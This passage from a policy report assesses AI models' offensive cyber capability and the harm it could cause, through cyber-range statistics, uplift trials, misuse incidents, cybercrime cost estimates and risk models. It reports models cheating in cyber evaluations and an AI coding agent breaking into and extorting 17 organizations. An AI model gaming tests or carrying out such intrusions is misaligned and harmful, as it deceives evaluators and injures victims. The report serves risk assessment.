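| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | under 1% to 45% |
| Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

The Kimi K3 result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When the model was tested, its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights within days.

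### What two successes in ten can tell us

The intervals in the table are wide because ten runs are very few. Take GPT-5.5's first result and suppose that the model's true completion rate is p, with each run independent of the others. The chance of two or more completions in ten runs is then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹,

which falls to 2.5% when p is about 2.5%. The chance of two or fewer is

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸,

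which falls to 2.5% when p is about 56%. Any rate between those values is reasonably compatible with the result. GPT-5.5 might have finished the attack once in forty tries or more than half the time.

Comparisons between models are unreliable for the same reason. If two models were equally able, a gap at least as wide as the one between 2 and 6 completions would still appear about 17% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. GPT-5.5 drew much attention in the spring for closely trailing Mythos Preview, with 2 completions to 3, but those counts were unlikely to reveal a difference between the models even if one existed.

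More runs would make the estimate more precise, and they aren't expensive. A tester needs roughly 60 runs to estimate a rate near 20% to within about 10 percentage points. At $85 each, those runs would cost around $5,000, though newer models may cost more.

An attacker also doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. On a real network, the first failure might alert someone, and the other four would then fail. A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs can avoid this by attacking five companies once each.

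The range still separates weaker models from stronger ones. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between Kimi K3 and Opus 5 only about 0.5% of the time. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models in the joint test. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 built no complete exploits, while the strongest models built an average of 20 out of 41.

The range no longer does much to distinguish the most capable models. Equally capable models could be expected to differ by eight completions to six, and AISI judges Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview to be similarly capable of this kind of attack.

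AISI has two harder ranges. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defenses, including antivirus software on every machine. In the results Anthropic reprinted, no model had completed Doing Life, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 on its best attempt. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview had reached step 21, so a model may complete the range soon.

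### Why a score needs its budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model in its tests finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a tester had stopped every run at 10 million, they would have recorded zero completions for every model, including Mythos Preview, even though the models would have been no safer.

Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions. AISI measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models have a horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours at 50 million. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation.

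The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. In February 2026, AISI used the smaller budget to estimate that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A small budget had little effect on the estimate for older models because they got stuck early.

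What attackers gain from a model also depends on the tools they use with it. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. When the firm gave the 15th-placed model a harness, software that directs a model through an attack, that model matched Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm itself considers the ranking the wrong lesson to draw from the test. A developer who tests a model with plain tools may therefore clear it for release and later find that someone else's software has made it much more dangerous.

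### Missing defenders and other distortions

Other features of these tests make models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, and the most important is probably the absence of defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the only skill tested that directly concerns staying hidden, Astra scored 52%, up from 51%. A model could become excellent at attacking unmonitored networks without becoming much better at attacking monitored ones.

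Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong and complete protection. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion that Astra can develop new exploits "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The two may have meant different things by a protected system, and OpenAI also ran its own expert tests on hardened browsers and operating systems. Still, the outside testers found a limit that matters to anyone using the "Critical" label to estimate harm.

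Test results can also mislead because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that succeeds through a shortcut that exists only in the test hasn't shown that it could succeed on a real network, so testers have to read the records of a run as well as count the successes.

In the joint study that included Kimi K3, the testers also switched off the American models' safeguards. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but ordinary customers can't do it, so those models' scores apply to an attacker who has stolen the model, obtained trusted access or found a way past its safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so its single completion is closer to what an anonymous user could get.

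Anterola and colleagues, who use the range in the harm model discussed later, call it the best available public proxy for autonomous attack ability, not a direct estimate of criminal success. That seems right. The range may well understate the danger to a small firm with old software and no security staff, because a criminal can spend more, use better tools and step in when the model gets stuck. But it probably overstates the danger to a bank whose security team would notice the intruder by step five.

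### People with and without a model

None of the scores above measures uplift directly. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its main set and had experts estimate times for the rest, so it can compare experts working without AI to a model working alone. But a release decision usually depends on what a person of ordinary skill can do with the model.

A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps attackers. Researchers give all participants the same task, give a randomly chosen half access to the model, and compare how many in each group succeed and how long they take. Novices and experts need separate trials, since a model may let a novice do something new but only save an expert time. The trial measures the gain from AI in general if the other half has only a search engine, and marginal risk if they have last year's public model.

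Small trials, like ten runs on a range, make it hard to tell a real effect from chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 of 20 novices complete an attack without the model and 8 of 20 complete it with the model. The success rate has doubled, but a gap at least this wide would appear about 30% of the time even if the model made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 people in each group. Recruiting that many is hard for a task that takes days, and harder if they have to be experts.

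A null result from a small trial is weak evidence that a model is safe to release. A short trial can also understate what attackers would gain, because a volunteer who uses the model for two days won't learn to use it as well as a criminal who has worked with it for six months and expects to be paid.

### Attacks that somebody caught

Incidents avoid these problems because they involve real attackers, victims and defenses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two that Anthropic investigated in 2025.

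A criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent, a model that can run commands as well as write code, to extort 17 organizations in one month. The criminal gave the agent preferences and a false cover story. The agent looked for ways into the victims' networks, entered them, stole data and wrote each victim a tailored ransom note, demanding up to $500,000.

In the second case, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used AI to spy on government agencies, technology companies and other targets. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work with little human supervision.

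The attackers in the two cases seem to have gained different things. The extortionist apparently gained skill. Such a person probably couldn't have broken into 17 organizations in a month by himself, although he might have hired help or bought tools. The state-sponsored group presumably already had capable people, so it mostly gained labor. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. This is an upper limit, because a share of operations isn't the same as a share of working hours, and because the remaining human work may be the slowest part.

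Both cases happened before any model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test. A model that would have failed that test still helped a low-skilled criminal attack 17 real organizations. He probably didn't need a model that could finish a 32-step attack unaided, because he could choose easy targets and help the model when necessary. A developer who treats failure on a cyber range as proof of safety would have overlooked this kind of misuse.

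Jackson and colleagues call the change between the two cases a critical turning point. The cases prove that such attacks are possible, but two investigations by one company can't show how common they are. We don't know how many other criminals tried the same thing and failed, or succeeded unnoticed. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own services, and no developer can watch someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The recorded cases may therefore become less representative as more capable open models appear. Anthropic also has mixed interests, since such a report advertises both its vigilance and the power of its product.

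Jackson and colleagues also mention North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability who used AI to hold engineering jobs at large American companies, and ransomware sellers with no expertise in encryption. These examples support the view that AI can substitute for missing skills, but they don't show how much extra money was lost.

The Hugging Face incident of 2026, after which OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing, doesn't count here because it wasn't malicious use.

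### Looking for a rise in cybercrime

If models help criminals a great deal, cybercrime should eventually rise. The obvious check is to compare the number of attacks before and after a model's public release. Lambert made an informal version of this comparison, observing that little had visibly changed a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3.

A proper study of how model releases affect cybercrime would face several obstacles. Releases come too close together to compare clean periods before and after each one. The most capable models often go to vetted users first, so their release dates are a poor guide to when criminals got access. Attackers then need time to learn to use the models, and victims may not discover an intrusion for months. Police operations, cryptocurrency prices and wars also change the amount of cybercrime.

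Defenders may use a model to prevent attacks in the same months that others use it to commit them, so a study of attack numbers would measure only the net effect. Counting published vulnerabilities instead would also be a mistake. The rush of disclosures in October 2026 might mean that attackers had more to work with, that defenders were searching harder, or both.

Researchers could better measure a model's effect on crime by comparing crimes it should make easier with crimes it shouldn't affect. If a model writes exploits well, for example, break-ins through software flaws should increase relative to break-ins with stolen passwords. Even this comparison could mislead, because criminals may switch from one method to the other without committing more crimes.

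The totals are so large that any such study could miss substantial harm. A model that raised the FBI's 2024 complaint count by 2% would add about 17,000 complaints, but a publicity campaign encouraging victims to report could easily have the same effect. Reported losses that year were $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound on the harm. If losses ordinarily move by 10% from one year to the next, a model could add $1.6 billion without the increase being detectable in the totals. That is more than the $1 billion ceiling in the earlier example, so steady losses after a release wouldn't show that the developer had stayed under it.

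## How large the harm could be

Cyberattacks do great damage in two ways. Most frauds, thefts and ransom demands are small, but millions of them add up over a year. Much more rarely, a single attack cripples thousands of organizations within days. A new AI model could make either kind of harm worse. Estimates of the everyday harm come mainly from surveys of victims, while estimates of the rare kind come from a few past attacks, hypothetical scenarios and the opinions of about twenty people.

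### A year of cybercrime

Estimating the cost of a 1% rise in cybercrime requires knowing what cybercrime costs now, and published figures range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies the governance of AI, compares 27 estimates and then puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total covers both attacks on computers and fraud committed using them. It includes fraud partly because thieves often sell stolen personal data to fraudsters, so much of the harm from a break-in reaches ordinary people later.

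| Part | Calculation | Rounded result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and institutions | $726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 | $200 billion |
| Individuals | $49 × 1.25 ÷ 30% × 267 million × 3.8 | $200 billion |
| Security spending | Half of $200 billion | $100 billion |

The business figure starts from a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had experienced a breach or attack, and 16% of those suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money. The worst incident cost these victims £8,260 on average, or $726 per firm when spread across every firm in the country. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to cover each victim's other incidents, by 1.4 million firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's.

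The multiplier of 3 is a guess, and the business total depends heavily on it. If only the worst incident cost a victim anything, the total would fall to about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on a typical victim were as bad as the worst one, it would be about $1.2 trillion. The multiplier is near the low end of this range because a few incidents probably cause most of the damage. The survey also got cost data from fewer than 80 large firms, so including or missing one giant employer could change the average.

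For individuals, the estimate starts from a 2020 survey in which about 10,000 American adults reported their losses from six kinds of cybercrime. The average loss was $49 per adult, and $38 of that came from bank and card fraud against about 1% of them. After adjusting for inflation, Lukosiute and colleagues divide by 30%, the share of cybercrimes against individuals that the six kinds made up at the time. Investment scams have since grown, and the share for 2024 is 14% in the paper's table, although the printed calculation uses 30%. Dividing by 14% would give about $440 billion for individuals and raise the overall total to about $740 billion. That total is still inside the interval, which is a good reason to rely more on the interval than on the central figure.

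The last part of the estimate is global security spending, which market researchers put at between $155 billion and $244 billion in 2024. The estimate includes only half of a rough midpoint, to avoid double-counting the cost of cleaning up after incidents. Including this spending makes sense, since people wouldn't need it in a world without cybercrime. But if fear of a new model led companies to buy better protection, the measured harm would rise even if crime stayed level.

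As a check, the FBI's $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024 would scale up to $631 billion worldwide if victims report one crime in ten, or about $70 billion if they report nine in ten. This supports little more than the order of magnitude.

The trillion-dollar figures are much weaker. The security company eSentire put the cost of cybercrime at $9.5 trillion for 2024 without publishing a method, and companies that sell protection have an incentive to publicize large numbers. In 2018 the research organization RAND produced three totals, of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The two lower totals come from models of how much attackers could destroy or steal, without accounting for how likely an attack is. The $10.1 trillion model treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The highest total, about 22% of the world's output, assumes that all companies in an industry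 lose the same share of revenue as those in a database of about 900 incidents, which were mostly included because they were unusually expensive. People who quote RAND's totals as yearly losses are misreading them, because RAND was estimating exposure.

### When a small percentage is a billion dollars

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a model that increases it by 0.2% adds $1 billion, the amount that California's AI law uses. An increase of 2% adds $10 billion, and 20% adds $100 billion. The required increase changes with the baseline:

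| Added yearly harm | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

Criminals could reach these amounts without a new kind of attack, by committing the same frauds somewhat faster. An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, believes that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. That is plausible, because $20 billion is only 4% of $500 billion. But some of those attacks would have happened without AI.

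Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to detect increases caused by AI. This is certainly right for small increases, but may be too pessimistic for large ones. A survey that misses half of all crime can still show a trend if it misses half every year. Bank and card fraud, for example, hit about 1.1% of the Americans surveyed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in victims, researchers would need to survey about 36,000 people before the rise and another 36,000 after it. For a 2% rise, they would need about 3.6 million each time. For a 0.2% rise, they would need 360 million, more than all the adults in the United States.

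A developer could therefore exceed a $1 billion limit without it showing up in victim surveys or the FBI's totals. The limit can still guide a decision before release, when everyone relies on estimates anyway, but nobody can enforce it afterward by looking at losses. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest instead tracking a representative set of crimes for signs such as AI-written code in malicious software or changes in hiring by fraud gangs. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether AI had increased the damage by, say, 20%. Their judgment would be an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it is probably the best available option.

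### Worms that destroy data

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to the next by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that encrypted or wiped data in 2017, may be the most expensive cyberattacks ever. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. These figures are uncertain. The only academic study of NotPetya they found implies $9.1 billion, mostly from lost sales further down the supply chain, while scaling up a Ukrainian minister's estimate gives $2.6 billion.

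Both attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry contained an off switch, which a researcher triggered about seven hours after the attack began, and NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. WannaCry's infections had been doubling every 1.2 hours. Another 13 hours at that rate would have meant 444 million infected computers and, at the same cost per machine, $3.9 trillion in damage. Halstead and Righetti don't believe this figure, because defenders would have disconnected their systems and the worm would have run out of new targets. Their worst-case estimate for 2017 is roughly $100 billion, and they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today.

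They identify one main bottleneck, which they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit works on software that runs on more than 10 million machines, gives the attacker a high level of control, and doesn't need the victim to click on anything. Brokers pay millions of dollars for these exploits. The makers of both 2017 worms got theirs free when a group leaked tools developed by the US National Security Agency, and they released the worms within about two months of the leak. Before 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms, which suggests that many people would do so again if they could.

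A good objection to this account is that no lone hacker used the leaked tools to launch a major worm, even though they were available to everyone. Perhaps the rest of the work is harder than it looks, or fewer people want to cause that kind of damage than in 2005. Halstead and Righetti reply that the tools would have stayed effective for only about three months before patches spread, which may have been too little time for amateurs. A single leak is not enough evidence to tell which of these explanations is right.

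To estimate AI's effect, they imagine a model that enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. The developer has released it as open weights with no safeguards. They sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the leading states. For each class they multiply the chance that it is able to launch a damaging worm within a year by the chance that at least one member is willing. If the results are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one major worm is

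1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅),

and multiplying this by the damage from one worm gives the expected loss. The calculation stops at the first major worm, since that could lead to better defenses or to imitators.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three strongest classes of attackers have 1%, 3% and 5% chances of releasing a worm in a given year, and the other classes have none. The total chance of a worm is then 8.8%. If AI gives moderately skilled hackers a 10% chance, the total rises to 17.9%. If each worm does $50 billion of damage, the expected loss rises from $4.4 billion to $8.9 billion a year. The study's own estimates of the increase are roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty.

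### What about twenty respondents expected

Some of those estimates come from a survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, answered the first round in summer 2025. A second round that winter had 17 respondents, only four of them experts. First-round respondents were also asked directly about damage in 2026, with and without the imagined model.

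| Median answer | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups expected the chance of a $10 billion attack to roughly triple, and this agreement is more informative than the percentages. The median of eight experts lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one expert changing their answer could move it noticeably. Halstead and Righetti also recruited whichever experts were easy to reach, and they themselves consider the $10 billion and $15 billion figures implausible, because worms have done only about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. The dollar increases in the last two rows are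 therefore less trustworthy, and they are well above the risk model's $1 billion to $10 billion.

The survey then compared two policies with immediate open release of the model. Under the first, the developer keeps the weights and adds safeguards against misuse. Under the second, four large software companies and three vetted teams of bug hunters get the unrestricted model four months before the developer publishes the weights. The median respondent in each group expected both policies to lower the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

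Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers, and expected stronger groups to get around them or steal the weights. Several doubted that a four-month head start would give defenders enough time. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of common software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. If patching takes three months, defenders have about one month to find the flaws and write the fixes. Some respondents added that publishing the weights later would cancel much of the benefit.

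The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though a later chapter of the study gives 2032 and 2030. Either way, the forecasts now look too late, because respondents made them before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Claude model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach their level.

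As of July, no single exploit that Anthropic had described met all the criteria for this level. The closest could take over FreeBSD servers without anyone clicking on anything, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to qualify. The GLM-5.3 exploits for Firefox don't qualify because the victim has to visit a web page. The level is also defined by what moderately skilled people can do with a model, so confirming that a model has reached it would take a trial with human participants, and a model could pass the level before anyone runs such a trial.

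### A week without power for 100 million people

In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. This implies a loss of about $143 per person per day. Such an outage would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. In 2015, a Russian military unit cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours (*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023). If that outage lasted six hours, people lost about 1.2 million person-hours of power. The US outage would total about 16.8 billion, or 14,000 times as much.

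Van der Merwe examines two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging important equipment, or starting and sustaining a cascade of failures. Either would require attackers to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, so a high score on a test of exploit writing is much weaker evidence of this danger than of the danger from worms.

He concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor reason to take costly precautions aimed specifically at it. A model that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably be more dangerous in other ways. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside a war. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, warns in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that the United States might not respond only in cyberspace.

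But fear of retaliation does little to prevent accidents. Experts who spoke to Axios tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that more attacks could make an accidental catastrophe more likely. NotPetya is a partial precedent, because the worm was aimed at Ukraine but did most of its financial damage elsewhere.

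A state could also choose a smaller attack. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attackers cut power to about 1 million American customers, intending to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. Van der Merwe considers $10 billion grid attacks qualitatively easier than $100 billion ones, and thinks they may provide more useful capability thresholds. This seems right, because a threshold set at a near-impossible attack gives no warning of smaller ones.

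Loss estimates for a large blackout vary widely. The insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a blackout affecting 93 million Americans could cause up to $1 trillion in losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*. That is ten times van der Merwe's figure for about as many people. Johansmeyer (2025), however, stresses that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible and finds no significant civil unrest in the past blackouts he compares. The United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official told Semafor that the grid's expansion to power AI is giving attackers more targets (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

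### Comparing steady losses with rare disasters

The worm scenario adds an expected $1 billion to $10 billion a year in losses, as much as a 0.2% to 2% rise in ordinary cybercrime would. A developer who guards only against catastrophes could therefore overlook a larger expected loss from fraud and ransomware.

Equal expected costs are a poor reason to treat two risks alike. An extra $5 billion of fraud every year has the same expected cost as a 10% yearly chance of a $50 billion worm. The fraud falls on many people at different times, and banks and insurers can plan for it. The worm would hit companies, their suppliers and the firms that repair their systems in the same week. A rule based only on expected harm ignores this difference, which a frequency curve would show by plotting the likelihood of losses of each size.

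A developer also cannot count on discovering and correcting either fraud or a major worm after release, though the reasons differ. Fraud builds up slowly enough for a developer to withdraw a hosted model, but the early increase may be too small to notice. Everyone would notice a major worm, but WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, and even withdrawing a model that quickly would not stop a worm already spreading.

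### Harms that dollars measure badly

Lukosiute and colleagues leave out deaths, psychological trauma, stolen trade secrets, damage to national security and loss of trust in online services. They think some of these harms may well exceed the costs they counted.

A total in dollars can include deaths only if someone assigns them a dollar value. At an assumed $10 million each, 100 deaths from hospital outages would add $1 billion, the same as a 0.2% rise in cybercrime losses. Hardly anyone would notice that rise, but 100 such deaths would be a national scandal. The deaths would also be hard to count, because some of the patients were ill enough that they would have died anyway.

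Espionage can do serious harm with little visible financial loss. In 2015 Chinese hackers took security-clearance data on millions of Americans from the US Office of Personnel Management. The breach cost an estimated $760 million, less than a tenth of NotPetya's cost, but the main damage was to national security. Some spying causes no recorded loss for years. In the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon, intruders kept access to some networks for up to five years before anyone discovered them.

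Loss of trust is even harder to measure. Someone who stops banking online after a fraud loses the convenience for years, and surveys of stolen money don't record that loss. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that many small attacks could together help to gradually erode democracy. This is possible, but the effect would be extremely difficult to trace to a particular model.

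Measuring harm in dollars also gives less weight to poorer people. About three-quarters of NotPetya's infections were in Ukraine, where an official said the worm had wiped 10% of all computers. Germany's income per person was 17 times Ukraine's, so one of Halstead and Righetti's calculations counts a German infection as 17 times as costly as a Ukrainian one. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a lost dollar matters more to a poorer person. A developer who used their figures without correcting for this would understate the harm from an attack on a poor country.

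Estimates can also overstate the harm. When a worm shuts down a factory, customers may buy from a competitor, so the factory's lost sales are larger than the loss to society. Fraud moves money from a victim to a criminal, so the victim's loss also overstates society's loss if the criminal's gain counts as a benefit, though few people would count it.

Some of the worst harm falls on people who are neither the target nor the customer. The United Nations estimates that criminals may be holding around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. Cheap AI could reduce the demand for forced labor, or increase it by making each captive more profitable. Either change could happen while the amount stolen stayed the same. A limit meant to cover such harms has to be set in units that measure them directly, such as the number of people held in scam compounds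 or the days of emergency care that hospitals lose.

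## Turning test results into expected harm

A developer can't compare six completed runs on a cyber range with a harm limit of $1 billion a year, because the two are in different units. A risk model converts the test results into dollars of harm a year by estimating expected harm without the AI model and then with it.

For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

H = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage per success. The harm that an AI model adds is the difference between the two cases, summed over all types of attack:

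added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀).

The subscript 0 marks the values without AI, and 1 marks the values with it.

### A ransomware example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 20,000 ransomware attempts a year against small firms. They get into the network in half of these attempts. Once in, they reach the machines that matter 40% of the time, and once there, they lock the data before anyone stops them 30% of the time. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%, or 1,200 successful attacks a year. At $1 million of damage each, the expected harm is $1.2 billion a year.

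Multiplying the percentages is correct because each one applies only to attacks that have succeeded at the earlier steps. When attackers have several ways to complete a step, the modeler first calculates the chance that all of them fail. If phishing works against 37.5% of firms and exploiting a software flaw independently works against 20%, both fail 62.5% × 80% = 50% of the time, so the attackers get in the other 50% of the time.

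Suppose a developer releases an AI model to the public. Easier attacks attract more criminals, and attempts rise to 26,000. The model also raises the success rate of software exploits from 20% to 36%, so attackers get in 60% of the time. It raises the success rate of the second step from 40% to 50% and doesn't affect the third. The chance of success is now 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9%, and the expected harm is 26,000 × 9% × $1 million = $2.34 billion, which is $1.14 billion more than without the model.

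The extra attempts alone would have added $0.36 billion, and the better success rate alone $0.6 billion. The remaining $0.18 billion arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Even if AI made the first two steps certain to work, the third step would still limit the share of attacks that succeed to 30%.

If the developer instead offers the model through trusted access with an exposure factor of 0.05, the added harm falls to $57 million. Under a $1 billion ceiling, trusted access would therefore be acceptable and public release would not. But public release exceeds the ceiling only narrowly, and it would also be acceptable if the average damage per attack were $870,000 instead of $1 million.

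### From benchmark scores to nine risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by a team led by the organization SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state spying on another. The rest include data theft with purchased passwords, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of power utilities. The team kept only attacks for which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so a finding that AI helps with most of them partly reflects that selection.

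For each attack, the team selected the steps it required from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog that sorts intruders' actions into 14 categories. The team then linked the parameters to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report flaws. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate the chance that a given step of the attack would succeed if an AI model could solve a particular task and every easier one.

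For ransomware against small firms, each expert had to estimate ten parameters at five levels of task difficulty, which meant 50 estimates, each with a plausible range. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave their estimates, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then estimated again. Covering all nine attacks would have required thousands of estimates, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight. It prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

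The estimates are combined using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks one expert, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. This gives a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest proportional rise. A hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks raised losses further. No single parameter explained the increases. AI mainly increased the number of attacks in some scenarios and their quality or damage in others. It didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones. AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

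Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder such capable attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the no-AI baseline, which lowered the averages regardless of how useful AI is, so the falls are poor evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

Both humans and simulated experts answered the questions about ransomware against small firms. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human estimates could imply a total increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk considerably. Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert's estimate of a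 parameter with AI was a third of its value without AI, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and those numbers are also out of date. The "best AI" results were based on a Cybench score of 55%, but in July 2026 Anterola and colleagues reported a top score of about 93% and rejected the benchmark as too easy.

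Data from trials with human participants could replace some of the experts' guesswork. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a statistical model on past trials to predict a new AI model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a set limit. This should work well for minor updates, but it needs enough past cyber trials to train on. The prediction would be least reliable for an AI model far more capable than any in those trials, which is when a developer would need it most.

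### A network that updates

The SaferAI team modeled attacks as chains of steps and left out how defenders would respond. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a broader kind of model called a Bayesian network. Each node is a variable with several possible states, such as a weak or a strong email filter. Arrows show which variables influence which others, and a table at each node lists how likely each of its states is, given the states of the nodes that influence it. The last node can represent a risk threshold, with states from "low" to "intolerable."

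The example diagram is about phishing. Its nodes include how well an AI model writes and how good an employer's email filter is, and the final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The diagram is an illustration, so the following probabilities are invented.

| Quality of the AI's messages | Opened, with a strong filter | Opened, with a weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% | 30% |
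| Ordinary | 2% | 10% |

Suppose analysts see a 40% chance that a new AI model writes phishing emails at expert quality. An employee would open an expert-quality email 15% of the time and an ordinary one 4% of the time. The overall chance that an employee opens an email written by the model is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 4% = 8.4%.

Testers then try the AI model, and its messages look expert to them. Suppose that this happens 90% of the time when the quality really is expert and 20% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of expert quality rises from 40% to

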